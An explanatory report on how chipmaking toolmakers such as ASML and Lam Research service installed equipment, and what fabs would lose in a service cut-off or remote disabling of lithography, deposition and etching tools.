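# Vendor servicing and remote disabling of chipmaking equipment

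## Chipmaking tools and the companies that maintain them

Semiconductor manufacturing equipment turns blank silicon wafers into computer chips. The industry calls the machines tools, the factories that house them fabs, and the companies that build them toolmakers. Toolmakers usually maintain the tools they sell for years after delivery, providing engineers, spare parts and software to keep each tool within its tolerances. A fab that lost this help would probably make fewer good chips over time.

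Governments now see that commercial arrangement as a means of control. The United States requires its citizens and companies to hold a licence to service tools in Chinese fabs that make advanced chips. The Netherlands and Japan have narrower rules. Press reports in 2024 said that the most advanced machines in Taiwan could be disabled if China invaded. How much power this gives governments depends on what the tools do, who makes them and what maintaining them involves.

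### How a wafer becomes a chip

A wafer is a thin disc of silicon, 300 mm across in modern fabs. The fab builds chips on it in layers, with transistors at the bottom and wiring above, and most layers go through a similar cycle.

The cycle starts with a deposition tool, which lays a film of insulator, metal or semiconductor over the wafer inside a sealed chamber. The film is sometimes only a few atoms thick. A machine called a track then coats the film with a light-sensitive material, the resist. Next, a lithography scanner projects a reduced image of a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer, onto a small field of the wafer, and repeats this field by field until it has covered the whole wafer. The wafer returns to the track, where a developer washes away part of the resist and leaves the rest in the shape of the pattern. An etching tool, usually working with plasma, then transfers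 the pattern to the film by removing the film wherever the resist no longer covers it.

Between these steps, inspection and measurement tools detect stray particles, measure line widths and check that each layer is aligned with the one below to within a few nanometres. They do not alter the wafer, but without them a fab would discover faults only weeks later, when finished chips failed their tests.

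A wafer for an advanced chip spends months in the fab and goes through this cycle dozens of times, returning repeatedly to every kind of tool. A large fab has many etching chambers and can route wafers around a broken one, but it cannot work around the loss of all its tools of one kind.

### EUV and immersion DUV

Lithography limits how fine a pattern can be. The usual formula for that limit is R = k₁ × λ / NA. R is half the distance from one printed line to the next, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k₁ covers everything else about the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure.

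Two kinds of scanner matter most here:

- **Immersion DUV** (deep ultraviolet) uses light of 193 nm and puts water between the lens and the wafer. The water allows an NA of 1.35, where air would cap it at 1. The formula gives a limit of about 36 nm.
- **EUV** (extreme ultraviolet) uses light of 13.5 nm. Air and glass absorb that wavelength, so the beam travels through a vacuum and mirrors take the place of lenses. The standard machine has an NA of 0.33, for a limit of about 10 nm.

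A newer EUV design, High NA, raises the numerical aperture to 0.55 and lowers the resolution limit to about 6 nm. It is only beginning to reach customers. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines, recorded revenue for two High NA systems in the last quarter of 2025.

Chipmakers name their processes "7 nm" or "3 nm", but these names, or nodes, are rough labels for a generation of technology and do not correspond closely to these limits. The finest wires in a typical 7 nm chip repeat about every 40 nm, which makes R about 20 nm, too fine for one immersion exposure but easily within EUV's range. A fab with only immersion scanners can still make these wires by multiple patterning, which splits one layer's pattern among several masks and prints and etches each in turn. This requires more passes through more tools, and each pass adds a chance of misalignment.

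Immersion DUV can print everything from older chips down to the 7 nm generation, and somewhat beyond it at rising cost. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional panel that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, notes that the Netherlands has kept EUV out of China. SMIC, the largest Chinese contract chipmaker, was still building chips at least as advanced as 7 nm for the electronics company Huawei by 2023. Leading fabs use EUV for the critical layers of their 5 nm and 3 nm chips, and immersion DUV for many of the other layers.

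AI chips benefit greatly from the finer patterns because they do many calculations in parallel. Smaller transistors let a designer fit more of them on a chip and run each on less power, so a data centre with a fixed electricity supply can do more computing. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, versions of Blackwell, the 2025 flagship of the American company Nvidia, had roughly two to four times the performance of Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C. Finer printing does not explain the whole gap, because chip design, memory and packaging also differ.

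Makers of NAND flash, the memory in solid-state drives, gain capacity by stacking layers, so line width is not the right measure for these chips. The US threshold for an advanced NAND chip is 128 layers. Making such stacks depends most on deposition and etching, so a country could hold a strong position in chipmaking without building lithography scanners.

### The toolmakers

Five companies have an estimated 80–85% of the world market for chipmaking tools. Three are American, one is Dutch and one is Japanese. The descriptions in the table are based on the committee's.

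| Toolmaker | Country | Main tools | Rivals among large toolmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | United States | Most kinds except lithography scanners and tracks | KLA, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron |
| ASML | Netherlands | Lithography scanners | Canon and Nikon, mostly in older lithography; none in EUV |
| KLA | United States | Inspection and measurement | Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron |
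| Lam Research | United States | Etching, deposition, cleaning | Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Tracks, etching, deposition, cleaning | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA |

ASML has the most extreme position, with about 83% of the lithography market. *ASML raises revenue forecast amid sustained AI demand* (van der Ceelen, 2026) describes it as the only company in the world making the most advanced systems. ASML also dominates immersion DUV, though Nikon of Japan sells immersion scanners too. A fab planning a new production line can often choose between two or three suppliers of deposition, etching and inspection tools.

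A fab's choice of supplier narrows sharply once the tool is installed. If a fab picked Lam Research over Tokyo Electron for an etching step, its machine uses Lam's parts and software, and Tokyo Electron's engineers are poorly placed to repair it. Changing supplier means buying another machine and adjusting the process until it yields good chips again. Market shares in new tools therefore understate how much a fab depends on each company whose tools it already owns.

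Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC offer an alternative, but their market share was small in 2023. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a 2024 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, put it at 3.2% of world sales and 9.6% of purchases within China. The investment research firm Bernstein estimated the share within China at 15%. Nearly all of the Chinese toolmakers' equipment was used to make older kinds of chip. Chinese fabs and the five big toolmakers depend on each other, since the fabs spent $38 billion on the companies' tools and services in 2024, which was 39% of the companies' revenue.

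The toolmakers also have suppliers they cannot replace. ASML gets its lenses and mirrors from one German company, Carl Zeiss SMT, and has told investors that if Zeiss stopped supplying them, ASML "would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business".

### What a service contract covers

Servicing is everything that keeps an installed tool working: scheduled maintenance, repair, calibration, spare parts, software updates and technical advice. It begins before the tool runs. According to CSIS, toolmakers train their customers' staff, and before the US rules of October 2022 their work for Chinese makers of advanced chips could include planning the facility, installing and repairing the equipment, and solving problems in operation. Industry sources told CSIS that some toolmakers had even done contract research on advanced manufacturing processes for Chinese clients. A fab that loses such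 help, which goes well beyond repair, may keep its current tools running but find the next generation of chips much harder to develop.

Some fabs pay a fixed fee for full cover, others buy parts and engineer visits as they need them, and many have an arrangement in between. A service contract typically specifies how often engineers will maintain the tool, how fast they must respond to a breakdown and which parts the fee includes. It may also set a target for availability, the share of time a tool is fit to run. One percentage point of availability is about 88 hours a year, which is a costly loss on an EUV machine that sells for hundreds of millions of dollars.

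The fab's own technicians do much of the daily work, such as cleaning chambers, replacing parts that wear out quickly and restarting tools after minor faults. Toolmakers usually also station field service engineers at large customers' sites. These engineers are often hired locally and may spend years at one site. They carry out more extensive maintenance and diagnose faults that the fab's staff cannot. According to ASML's 2025 annual report, the company's customer support engineers now use AI to read machine diagnostics and better time preventive maintenance.

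For installations, major upgrades and rare failures, the toolmaker flies in specialists who may know little beyond one subsystem. Subcontractors do work such as moving machines, fitting pipes and refurbishing used parts. Independent firms also service older tools, for which second-hand parts are easier to find.

Because of this division of labour, a fab with experienced staff and a full parts store would run almost normally without its resident engineers in the first days of a cut-off. Problems would begin when a tool needed a part that only the toolmaker makes or a specialist whom only the toolmaker employs.

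### The size of the business

ASML reports its sales of services and upgrades for machines already working in customers' fabs as Installed Base Management. Its second-quarter results define this as "net service and field option sales" (ASML, 2026). Field options are the upgrades, such as faster exposure, an example from Heise's *Lithography systems*. The most recent quarterly figure for these sales is in Nordqvist (2026), *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*.

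| Period | Total sales | Service and upgrades | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full year 2025 | €32.7bn | €8.2bn | 25% | ASML |
| First quarter 2026 | €8.77bn | €2.49bn | 28% | ASML |
| Second quarter 2026 | €9.33bn | €2.76bn | 30% | ASML |
| Third quarter 2026 | €11.7bn | €3.29bn | 28% | Nordqvist |

The first three quarters of 2026 add up to about €8.5 billion, more than all of 2025. Part of the growth comes from routine maintenance. In *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen*, ASML's finance chief attributed the 2025 increase mainly to the growing installed base. That base will keep growing, because ASML has capacity to build around 65 standard EUV machines and 130 immersion DUV machines in 2026 and plans to raise both figures by 30% for 2027.

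Upgrades account for much of the recent jump, however. In the second quarter the business brought in €300 million more than the company had forecast, which ASML (2026) attributed to customers wanting more output from the machines they had. Upgrades were again surprisingly strong in the third quarter, according to Trend's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026). ASML expects demand to exceed its planned supply of new machines in both 2027 and 2028, which gives fabs a strong reason to speed up their old ones.

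The €3.29 billion is therefore a poor measure of dependence. The quarterly figures do not separate upgrades from the repairs that keep a machine running, although a fab that misses an upgrade keeps printing at its current speed. Price can also understate dependence, since a cheap part can idle a very expensive scanner if only one company makes it.

### Refusing tools, refusing service and stopping a tool

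A toolmaker, or a government with authority over one, can put pressure on a fab in three ways.

Refusing to sell new tools leaves the installed ones running, so the harm falls on the fab's plans to expand or to move to finer chips. CSIS cites Reuters reporting that Washington persuaded the Dutch government in 2019 to cancel a licence to export EUV equipment to SMIC. SMIC kept making chips with immersion DUV scanners, and China kept buying them. More than half of the immersion systems that ASML sold in 2024 went there. Refusing to sell only the best machines thus left China with more foreign tools to maintain.

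A toolmaker can refuse to service the tools a fab already owns, which then gradually perform worse as parts wear out and settings drift. It might refuse only in part, withdrawing its engineers but continuing to ship parts, or repairing a machine but declining to upgrade it. The fab can keep its tools running for a while with its own technicians, stored parts and outside contractors, though how long varies with the kind of tool.

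Remote disabling means stopping a tool from outside the fab. The toolmaker acts on the machine, whereas in the other two cases it only declines to act. Remote disabling requires a technical means of stopping the tool, which refusing service does not, and its effect does not depend on a part failing. The 2024 reports about Taiwan concerned remote disabling, while the American, Dutch and Japanese export rules for China rely on refusal by toolmakers.

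## What a lithography machine needs from its maker to keep running

How quickly a tool degrades without servicing depends on its components. Fabs have fewer alternatives for lithography scanners than for any other tool. ASML has a monopoly in EUV scanners and, according to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), accounts for 90% of immersion DUV shipments. To repair a scanner without ASML, a fab would need the right part and someone able to fit it, and would then have to restore the machine to nanometre accuracy.

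### The EUV light source

No lamp or laser can produce enough light at 13.5 nm directly, so an EUV machine makes its light from tin. A generator shoots molten droplets through a near-vacuum. One laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger one turns it into a plasma about 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun. The latest commercial sources do this 60,000 times per second, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*. The plasma gives off EUV light, which a curved mirror called the collector gathers and directs into the scanner.

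The light source contains most of the parts that wear quickly. In 2018 slides on the website of EUV Litho, a lithography workshop organiser, ASML attributed the source's availability to a reliable drive laser, a reliable and long-lived droplet generator, automation, and protection for the collector. The droplet generator has to push tin through a fine nozzle at a steady rate, and a blockage or an unstable stream cuts off the light. The generator also uses up its tin, and by 2019 ASML had added an inline refill system, which should have made stops to refill it shorter or less frequent.

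The collector faces the plasma and reflects less light as tin settles on it. Tin splatter was one reason EUV took years to become ready for mass production, according to heise online's *EUV Lithography*. Flattening the tin droplets first has since reduced the splatter. According to Chen's *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*, ASML presented figures in 2021 showing that a collector's performance dropped by 10% after 200 billion pulses, or about 46 days at 50,000 pulses per second.

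At 60,000 pulses per second, the same number of pulses takes 39 days, though newer collectors may last longer. At that rate of loss, an unreplaced collector would still deliver about 60% of its original light after six months. The scanner could compensate by exposing each field for longer, so wafer output would fall gradually before the machine became useless, though other parts of the source might well fail first.

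Replacing a collector took under eight hours on the machine ASML presented in 2019, which had a modular vessel around the plasma. Technicians can clean a used collector and reuse it. ASML says in a company profile that its factory in Linkou, Taiwan, cleans collectors, among other jobs. A war over Taiwan could therefore disrupt EUV machine maintenance in other countries too, unless ASML can clean enough collectors elsewhere.

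Keeping an EUV source running takes American and German companies as well as ASML, which is Dutch. The German company Trumpf makes the drive laser, which hits the droplets. In EUV Litho's *2026 EUVL and Source Workshop Abstracts* (2026), Jens Brunne, Trumpf's head of systems engineering for these lasers, credits their growing power with raising EUV output from 250 W to 600 W, and promises that the next design will be much easier to service. Much of the expertise on the droplet generator and the collector is at Cymer, ASML's light-source company in San Diego, where Fomenkov, who wrote *EUVL Exposure Tools for HVM* (2016), was based.

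### Vacuum, mirrors, stages and sensors

Pumps must keep the whole path of the EUV light at very low pressure. Their bearings and seals wear, and a leak dims the beam or contaminates the mirrors. Repairs inside the chamber take longer because the air has to be pumped out again afterward. Several companies make industrial vacuum pumps, so a fab could probably find outside help with the pumps more easily than with the rest of the machine.

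The mirrors beyond the collector should last much longer than it does because they are further from the tin, but they are very hard to replace. Each has more than 100 precisely engineered layers, and ASML developed them with Zeiss. Heat distorts them slightly, which the machine can correct, and contamination gradually reduces the light they reflect. A fab that damaged one could not make another, and after fitting a replacement it would have to realign the optics.

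Every scanner, EUV or DUV, also has two fast-moving stages. One carries the mask and the other the wafer, and they sweep in opposite directions while a slit of light passes over the field. *Photolithography Control System* (Zhang and Huang, 2024) describes how a scanner keeps them in step. The scanner's fastest control loops typically correct 50,000 times a second, and dedicated hardware synchronises the stages with the light because software alone would be too slow. A stage's motors, cables and hoses wear, and its position sensors drift.

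ASML says its lithography systems contain more than 100,000 sensors and actuators. Many probably matter little on their own, but a few can stop the machine if they fail, and finding the faulty one takes diagnostic software and experience. ASML buys about 80% of its materials from suppliers, so its own contribution to a repair is often knowing how thousands of purchased parts should work together.

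ASML organises that knowledge in layers. First-line engineers work on the machine in the fab. A second-line engineer reads its data remotely, plans the repair and asks the customer for time on the machine. Specialists in one subsystem, such as the stages, step in when the generalists can't solve a problem. The next layer is a regional support network. ASML's *Technical Support Engineer*, an advertisement for an EUV job in Phoenix, also lists passing know-how to the customer as a responsibility of customer support.

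An ASML engineer in Arizona says about 95% of problems are solved locally. "Locally" includes work by ASML's own staff at the site, so the figure doesn't show that a fab could solve 95% of its problems alone. It suggests that local engineers who stayed after a cut-off could handle most faults, provided they still had parts and software. The remaining 5% would accumulate, since each unsolved fault could leave a machine idle indefinitely.

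### The parts of an immersion DUV machine

An immersion scanner gets its light from an excimer laser, which sends an electric discharge through a gas mixture containing argon and fluorine. The laser fires a few thousand times a second, far less often than the tin-plasma source in an EUV scanner.

The discharge erodes the laser's electrodes, fluorine attacks the inside of the chamber, and the ultraviolet light slowly damages the laser's optics. The gas also needs regular replacement. Manufacturers therefore build these lasers from modules, so that a technician can change the discharge chamber, or the unit that narrows the light to a precise wavelength, and leave the rest in place.

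The lasers on ASML's immersion machines usually come from Cymer or Gigaphoton, a Japanese company. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes replacing an exhausted laser as a job for at least one ASML engineer. The part and the labour can come from different companies, so withdrawing ASML's engineers would not automatically stop Gigaphoton's deliveries. Beijing RSLaser might offer a Chinese replacement. A second supplier is less useful for day-to-day repairs, since one company's modules are unlikely to fit the other's laser, and a fab that switched suppliers might have to replace the whole laser and readjust the scanner to it.

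The projection lens, also made by Zeiss, is a tall stack of glass elements. It heats up as light passes through, and the scanner compensates by moving some of the elements slightly. Years of ultraviolet light can change the glass. A fab would seldom need a new lens, but it could hardly get one without ASML and Zeiss.

The water between the lens and the wafer has to stay at a constant temperature and be extremely pure and free of bubbles, because a bubble or particle in the light's path can leave a defect in the pattern. Filters clog and seals wear, but fabs already purify large amounts of water for other purposes, so their technicians can probably maintain the supply. The hood that holds the water under the lens is specific to the scanner, and a worn one can leave droplets on the wafer.

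The wafer stage gets the heaviest use. AEI says the immersion machines common in China process 275 to 330 wafers per hour. With 96 fields on each wafer, the layout ASML used in a 2019 speed test, the lower figure means about 26,000 exposures an hour, or about seven a second. The stage has to accelerate, scan at constant speed and stop for each one.

These machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, according to AEI, and ASML often does it on site in China. ChinaTalk describes servicing as constant, with engineers permanently stationed at the fabs to calibrate tools and swap parts. Both accounts can be true if the six-month interval refers to major scheduled work. An immersion scanner needs attention more often than every six months, but it does not necessarily stop on the day it misses a service.

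### Calibration and overlay

Overlay is how accurately one printed layer lands on the layer below. In 2019 ASML specified an overlay error of under 1.4 nm, about the width of 14 hydrogen atoms, for its EUV machine when the same scanner and wafer table printed both layers. The limit was 2 nm when two different scanners printed them.

To achieve this, the scanner measures small marks that the fab printed with an earlier layer. It compares their positions with where they should be and fits a model of the wafer to the differences. In its simplest form, the model for a point at (x, y) is:

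Δx = a + m·x − r·y

Δy = b + m·y + r·x

Here a and b are sideways shifts, m is the wafer's expansion and r is a small rotation. The scanner solves for all four and adjusts its movements to match. Real scanners use many more terms, because wafers also warp in irregular ways.

Silicon expands by about 2.6 parts per million for each degree Celsius, so if a wafer warms by one hundredth of a degree, a point at its edge, 150 mm from the centre, moves outwards by about 4 nm. That is twice the error ASML allowed between two machines. The scanner can correct for this expansion through m, but only if it measures the marks correctly.

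A badly calibrated machine can therefore run normally and make bad chips. If the sensor that reads the marks has drifted by 3 nm, the scanner will fit its model, detect nothing unusual and print the whole layer 3 nm out of place, and it will still count as available. Zhang and Huang make a related distinction between actions that only reduce output when they are late, such as loading a wafer, and those that ruin the exposure, such as moving the stages out of step with the light.

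Line width matters as well as position. ASML's *Strategic report* combines the two into edge placement error, the distance between where a feature's edge should be and where it is. If a line is 2 nm too wide, each edge is 1 nm out of place. If the line has also shifted 2 nm to the right, its right edge is 3 nm out and may touch the neighbouring feature. Too much light or poor focus can produce the same kind of fault even on a perfectly aligned layer.

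Fabs catch these errors by measuring wafers on separate tools and feeding the corrections back to the scanner. If they find a fault before etching, they can strip the resist and print the layer again, but after etching the damage is permanent. A fab can do much of this routine correction itself. After major work on a stage, sensor or lens, however, someone has to recalibrate the scanner with the right procedures and software, which may be harder than fitting the part.

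The consequences of losing calibration help depend on which chips the fab makes. A 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to AEI, and a fab without EUV has to print the dozen or so most critical layers in two to four exposures each, all of which have to line up. A scanner whose overlay error has grown to 4 or 5 nm may be useless for those layers but still good enough for much older chips. A fab might therefore lose its advanced production well before its scanners stop running.

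### Availability and missing parts

For unexpected breakdowns, engineers calculate availability from two averages:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

MTBF is the mean time between failures, counted here in running hours. MTTR is the mean time to repair, including any wait for parts. A toolmaker can improve availability by making failures rarer or repairs faster, and a cut-off mainly affects repairs.

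The table describes an imaginary module that fails after 500 hours of running, on average, and needs eight hours of work to replace. Only the wait differs from row to row.

| Where the part comes from | Wait | Time to repair | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fab's own store | None | 8 hours | 98.4% |
| The toolmaker, next day | 24 hours | 32 hours | 94.0% |
| An improvised source | 3 weeks | 512 hours | 49.4% |

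The middle row resembles normal service. In *Customer support*, ASML promises to deliver parts within 24 hours for more than 99% of requests, from stocks close to customers' machines. ASML says a stopped machine can cost a customer thousands of euros per minute. At €2,000 a minute, the three-week wait would cost about €60 million. Under a cut-off, nearby stocks would be little help if ASML still controlled them.

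If a machine has ten such modules, any of which can stop it, it is available about 86% of the time when the fab stocks spares for all ten. If one of those spares takes three weeks to obtain, availability falls to about 46%, even with the other nine in stock. How long a fab could hold out therefore depends more on which spares it has than on how many.

The formula leaves out planned maintenance. Published figures may or may not count it as downtime, so comparisons between years are rough. ASML's 2018 chart of EUV uptime, for example, showed planned upgrades separately.

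Chen reported that availability ranged from 75% to 95% across standard EUV machines by mid-2021. The recent figures are for High NA, the newer design. In *ASML's high-NA EUV tech shifts from R&D to production qualification phase*, van Gerven (2026) put its uptime at 80% in February and noted that a machine could be down for long periods even after the customer had accepted it. In *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*, van Gerven (2026) reported progress and two targets.

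| Date | Machines | Availability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Standard EUV | 75–95% | Chen |
| February 2026 | High NA EUV | 80% | van Gerven |
| July 2026 | High NA EUV | 84% | van Gerven |
| Fourth quarter 2026 (target) | High NA EUV | 90% | van Gerven |
| Longer term (target) | High NA EUV | 93% | van Gerven |

A machine that is available 84% of the time is down for about 58 days a year, and one available 93% of the time is down for about 26. In September 2026, only ten High NA machines were running, at four customers. ASML has been applying what it learned from maintaining standard EUV machines to the High NA ones, and each additional machine gives it more data on faults. A fab that maintained its machines without ASML would learn only from the ones it owned.

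Standard EUV is more mature, but the 2021 range is too old to show how reliable it is now. Dassen listed better availability for installed EUV machines among the aims of ASML's research spending in 2025, so the company evidently still saw room for improvement. All these figures come from machines with ASML's full support, so they don't directly measure how the machines would perform without it.

### Software and remote support

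Zhang and Huang put the control software of a lithography machine at more than 35 million lines of code, about twice the size of the Linux kernel they compared it with. ASML considers its control software indispensable for printing the smallest features. Software does not wear out, so a fab that stopped receiving updates could keep using the version it had. But it would miss fixes for newly discovered faults, and a replacement part of a newer design might not work with the old version.

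Diagnostic software is harder to do without. It helps engineers trace a fault through thousands of readings and predict which part will fail next. ASML is developing AI agents to look for the root causes of faults, but says EUV still relies heavily on human expertise. Another ASML job advertisement, *Senior Technical Support Engineer*, describes a global support centre for DUV that takes on difficult faults from several regions. A fab cut off from that support would lose access to cases that other customers had already solved.

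Toolmakers can also sell extra capabilities as licensed software. If a toolmaker refuses a new licence, the fab can't upgrade its machine, but existing functions should continue unless a licence expires. According to AEI, a US export rule of December 2024 restricted software that could adapt DUV machines for multiple patterning, and Chinese engineers have reportedly continued to develop their own tools.

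Complex factory tools usually also have a service mode, in which trained engineers can run tests and change settings that operators cannot. Without access to this mode, a fab might install a working part and still be unable to recalibrate the machine. ASML does train customers' engineers to troubleshoot and maintain its machines, at centres in the Netherlands and Taiwan, and its customer portal offers documentation and some software tools. How much a fab could do alone would depend partly on what its engineers had learned and downloaded before the cut-off.

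ASML connects remotely to customers' machines through a system called secureWISE. It has used the system since 2005 and supports all of its equipment with it, according to *A World-Wide-Secure-Web*, a presentation by an ASML engineer (Gerhardt, 2025). The system belongs to PDF Solutions, an American software company. It runs on the customer's premises, and ASML's requirements for it include encryption, firewalls and access control.

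ASML can use this connection to download data and monitor performance automatically, around the clock. Its engineers can view a machine's screen remotely and can take control of the screen "upon operator approval". Gerhardt also lists sending "authorized commands to equipment", but does not specify what the commands can do or who authorises them. The stated need for an operator's approval applies to control of the screen and may not apply to every other remote function. The mention of commands does not prove that ASML can shut a machine down.

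The remote connection has to pass through the fab's own network, so the customer can presumably cut it. That would keep ASML out, but it would also slow diagnosis, because the engineers in the fab would have to work without a colleague elsewhere reading the same data.

### Where DUV depends less on ASML

DUV and EUV machines differ most clearly in their light sources. A fab can buy DUV lasers from two established companies, but only ASML supplies complete EUV sources. A fab using DUV lasers also doesn't have to keep removing, cleaning and replacing collectors, and an immersion scanner has no vacuum path to maintain.

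DUV technology is older too, so more people know how to repair it. ChinaTalk points out that the engineers who service ASML's machines in China are mostly Chinese, and that Chinese fabs could hire them if ASML left. ASML might still send specialists from the Netherlands for certain jobs. China has no comparable group of engineers with EUV production experience, because it has never received the machines.

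Used machines could supply parts. About 95% of the lithography systems that ASML sold in the last 30 years are still in use, and the company refurbishes many for new owners. But these figures cover all its machines, and many are simpler than an immersion scanner. The fact that a dry DUV machine from the 1990s still runs is weak evidence of how long a modern immersion scanner could hold its overlay without help.

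Older machines have also needed their maker's help to keep running. ASML has run a programme for about ten years to keep the PAS 5500, a scanner family from the early 1990s, working until at least 2035. Some of its electronics had become obsolete, suppliers were ending support and experienced engineers were retiring. ASML has had to redesign circuit boards, recover lost documentation and reverse-engineer parts of its own product. A fab trying to do the same for an immersion scanner would start with less documentation than ASML had, and would still need a Zeiss lens if the old one failed.

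## What deposition and etching tools need from their makers

In deposition and etching tools, the gases and plasma that treat the wafer also attack or coat the inside of the chamber, whereas a lithography scanner wears mainly in its light source and moving parts. Fabs therefore routinely open and refit deposition and etching chambers. Their own technicians do much of the work, and many of the parts come from companies other than the toolmaker.

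### Inside the chambers

A typical tool has several process chambers and a robot that carries wafers to them through vacuum locks. If one chamber stops, the others can keep going, according to the glossary in *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026).

In chemical vapour deposition, a perforated plate called a showerhead spreads gases over a heated wafer, where they react and leave a solid film. Many tools add radio-frequency power, which turns the gases into a plasma and lets the reaction happen at a lower temperature. Atomic layer deposition lets the gases in one at a time, so each cycle adds at most about one layer of atoms. Sputtering, common for metals, knocks atoms off a solid target and gradually uses it up.

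The film that a deposition tool puts on wafers also grows on the tool's showerhead and chamber walls. Once it is thick enough, it flakes, and the flakes ruin chips. Many tools can remove this buildup without being opened. MKS's *Wafer Surface Cleaning* describes one method, in which a separate plasma source feeds reactive gas into the chamber and dissolves the deposits.

An etching chamber removes material instead. *Predicting Time-to-Failure of Plasma Etching Equipment using Machine Learning* (2019) explains that ions from a low-pressure plasma accelerate towards the wafer, where they knock material loose or react with it. The products should be gases, so that the pumps can carry them away, but some of the material sticks to the chamber as a polymer. The polymer sheds particles and changes the chamber's electrical behaviour, which changes the plasma. *Wafer-Level Etch Spatial Profiling for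 Process Monitoring from Time-Series with Time-LLM* (2026) uses data from ten-wafer lots etched with no cleaning between wafers, and the results drifted within each lot. Those wafers carried tiny mechanical devices, but a process for advanced chips could drift faster or slower.

The plasma also erodes the chamber. In *Investigation of the Etching Resistance of Yttrium Oxyfluoride Coating*, Tang, Lv and colleagues (2025) exposed protective coatings to chlorine plasma for 300 hours. The standard coating, yttrium oxide, lost 13 micrometres, and the best alternative lost about half as much. At that rate, a 200-micrometre layer of yttrium oxide would last about 190 days of continuous plasma, though the fab would probably have to replace the part much sooner because of loose particles.

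The focus ring, which surrounds the wafer and keeps the electric field level at its edge, also erodes. As the ring gets thinner, the field bends and ions strike the outermost chips at an angle. Seong, Lee and colleagues (2022) imitated this wear in *Characterization of an Etch Profile at a Wafer Edge* by raising small pieces of wafer above the electrode. A step of 0.6 mm tilted the holes nearest the edge by up to 2.5 degrees. In a hole 5 micrometres deep, a two-degree tilt moves the bottom sideways by about 175 nm, enough to miss the structure it should reach. Fabs therefore need to change the ring long before it wears through, though the exact timing depends on the process.

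### One maintenance cycle

Fabs often count cleaning intervals in hours of radio-frequency power. Plasma-Therm's *Chamber Cleaning*, a toolmaker's guide, gives a simple routine of 20 to 30 minutes of oxygen plasma after every ten hours of processing. Eventually deposits and worn parts make a more thorough job necessary. The industry calls it a wet clean, although Lam Research's *Chipmakers Achieve Higher Equipment Availability with WCO* (2021) says the only liquid now is usually deionised water on a lint-free wipe. A typical cycle has five stages:

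1. Technicians take the chamber out of production, flush out hazardous gases and let in air.
2. They open it, remove the worn parts and wipe the surfaces that stay in place.
3. They fit new or refurbished parts, close the chamber, pump out the air and check for leaks.
4. They run dummy wafers until the fresh surfaces settle. The patent *Plasma chamber conditioning* gives an example of 25 wafers at one minute each, and warns that without this step the first production wafers would suffer.
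5. They process test wafers and measure the results. If these are within limits, the fab qualifies the chamber, which means clearing it to perform a particular operation on a particular product.

According to the patent, operators don't know exactly how many dummy wafers a chamber needs for conditioning, so they usually run a fixed number on every chamber of the same type.

A wet clean took about 35 steps in 2000 and could take more than 150 by 2021, according to Lam Research, which put the failure rate at up to 30%. Lam was advertising a service to reduce failures, so it had a reason to quote a high figure. If 30% of attempts fail, a fab needs 1.4 attempts on average for each success. If the rate rose to 50% after a cut-off, the fab would need two attempts and could use up to 40% more test wafers and spare parts.

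Lam's service shows what a toolmaker contributes to maintenance done by the customer's staff. It includes a cart of special hand tools, step-by-step instructions in the local language, software that analyses past cleans, and an engineer who investigates failures. Lam says some fabs replace all their maintenance technicians within 18 months, which makes good instructions especially valuable. After a cut-off, a fab would keep its cart and any saved instructions but lose the engineer and any later corrections. Shen reports in *Lam introduces collaborative robot to boost fab efficiency* that Lam has also put a maintenance robot, Dextro, into several advanced fabs. Such robots could make cleans more reliable, but they could also give fabs one more machine that only Lam can support.

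### Which parts a fab can get elsewhere

Consumables are the easiest to get from another source. They include focus rings, showerheads and the pins that lift the wafer. *Fabrication, Microstructure and Plasma Resistance Behavior of Y–Al–Si–O (YAS) Glass-Ceramics* lists quartz, alumina and silicon carbide among their usual materials. A specialist firm can measure a used ring and machine a copy, but matching the original's purity and resistance to plasma is harder. A poor copy may shed particles or wear out early.

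Chinese companies are already working on such coatings. Tang's co-authors include staff of the chipmaker Shanghai Huali and the parts firm Chongqing Genori, and the team tested its coatings in an etching tool made by Lam. The ceramic powders came from the Japanese companies Nippon Yttrium and Shin-Etsu, so a local coating can still depend on foreign material. The samples were flat test pieces, and a finished part would still have to pass qualification in a production chamber.

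A fab can also stockpile consumables. With S spare rings, N chambers and a ring life of L hours, the stockpile lasts about S × L / N hours. An imaginary fab with 40 chambers and 200 spare rings that last 500 hours each could run for 2,500 hours, or about 15 weeks of continuous plasma. Running half the chambers would double that time but halve the output.

Shared components are harder to copy, but several companies make them and sell them to competing toolmakers. TechInsights' *Semiconductor Critical Subsystems and Components Market* counts gas-flow controllers, valves and pumps among them. The flow controllers meter each gas, the valves and pumps hold the pressure, and radio-frequency generators power the plasma. The main suppliers come from several countries:

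| Supplier | Country | Main components for these tools |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced Energy | United States | Radio-frequency generators |
| Edwards | United Kingdom | Vacuum pumps, exhaust-gas treatment |
| Horiba | Japan | Gas-flow controllers |
| Inficon | Switzerland | Vacuum gauges, leak detectors |
| MKS | United States | Radio-frequency generators, plasma sources, gas-flow controllers |
| VAT | Switzerland | Vacuum valves |

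According to McGuire's *Protecting the Foundation* (2025), the United States and Japan are the two largest suppliers of such subsystems, and toolmakers often design tools to accept competing versions. McGuire, a former US official who wants tighter export controls, regards this as a loophole, because a Chinese company that cannot buy an American component may be able to buy a Japanese one. Swapping components in an installed tool can take some work, because the new component has to fit, the tool's software has to accept its signals, and the fab has to requalify the chamber.

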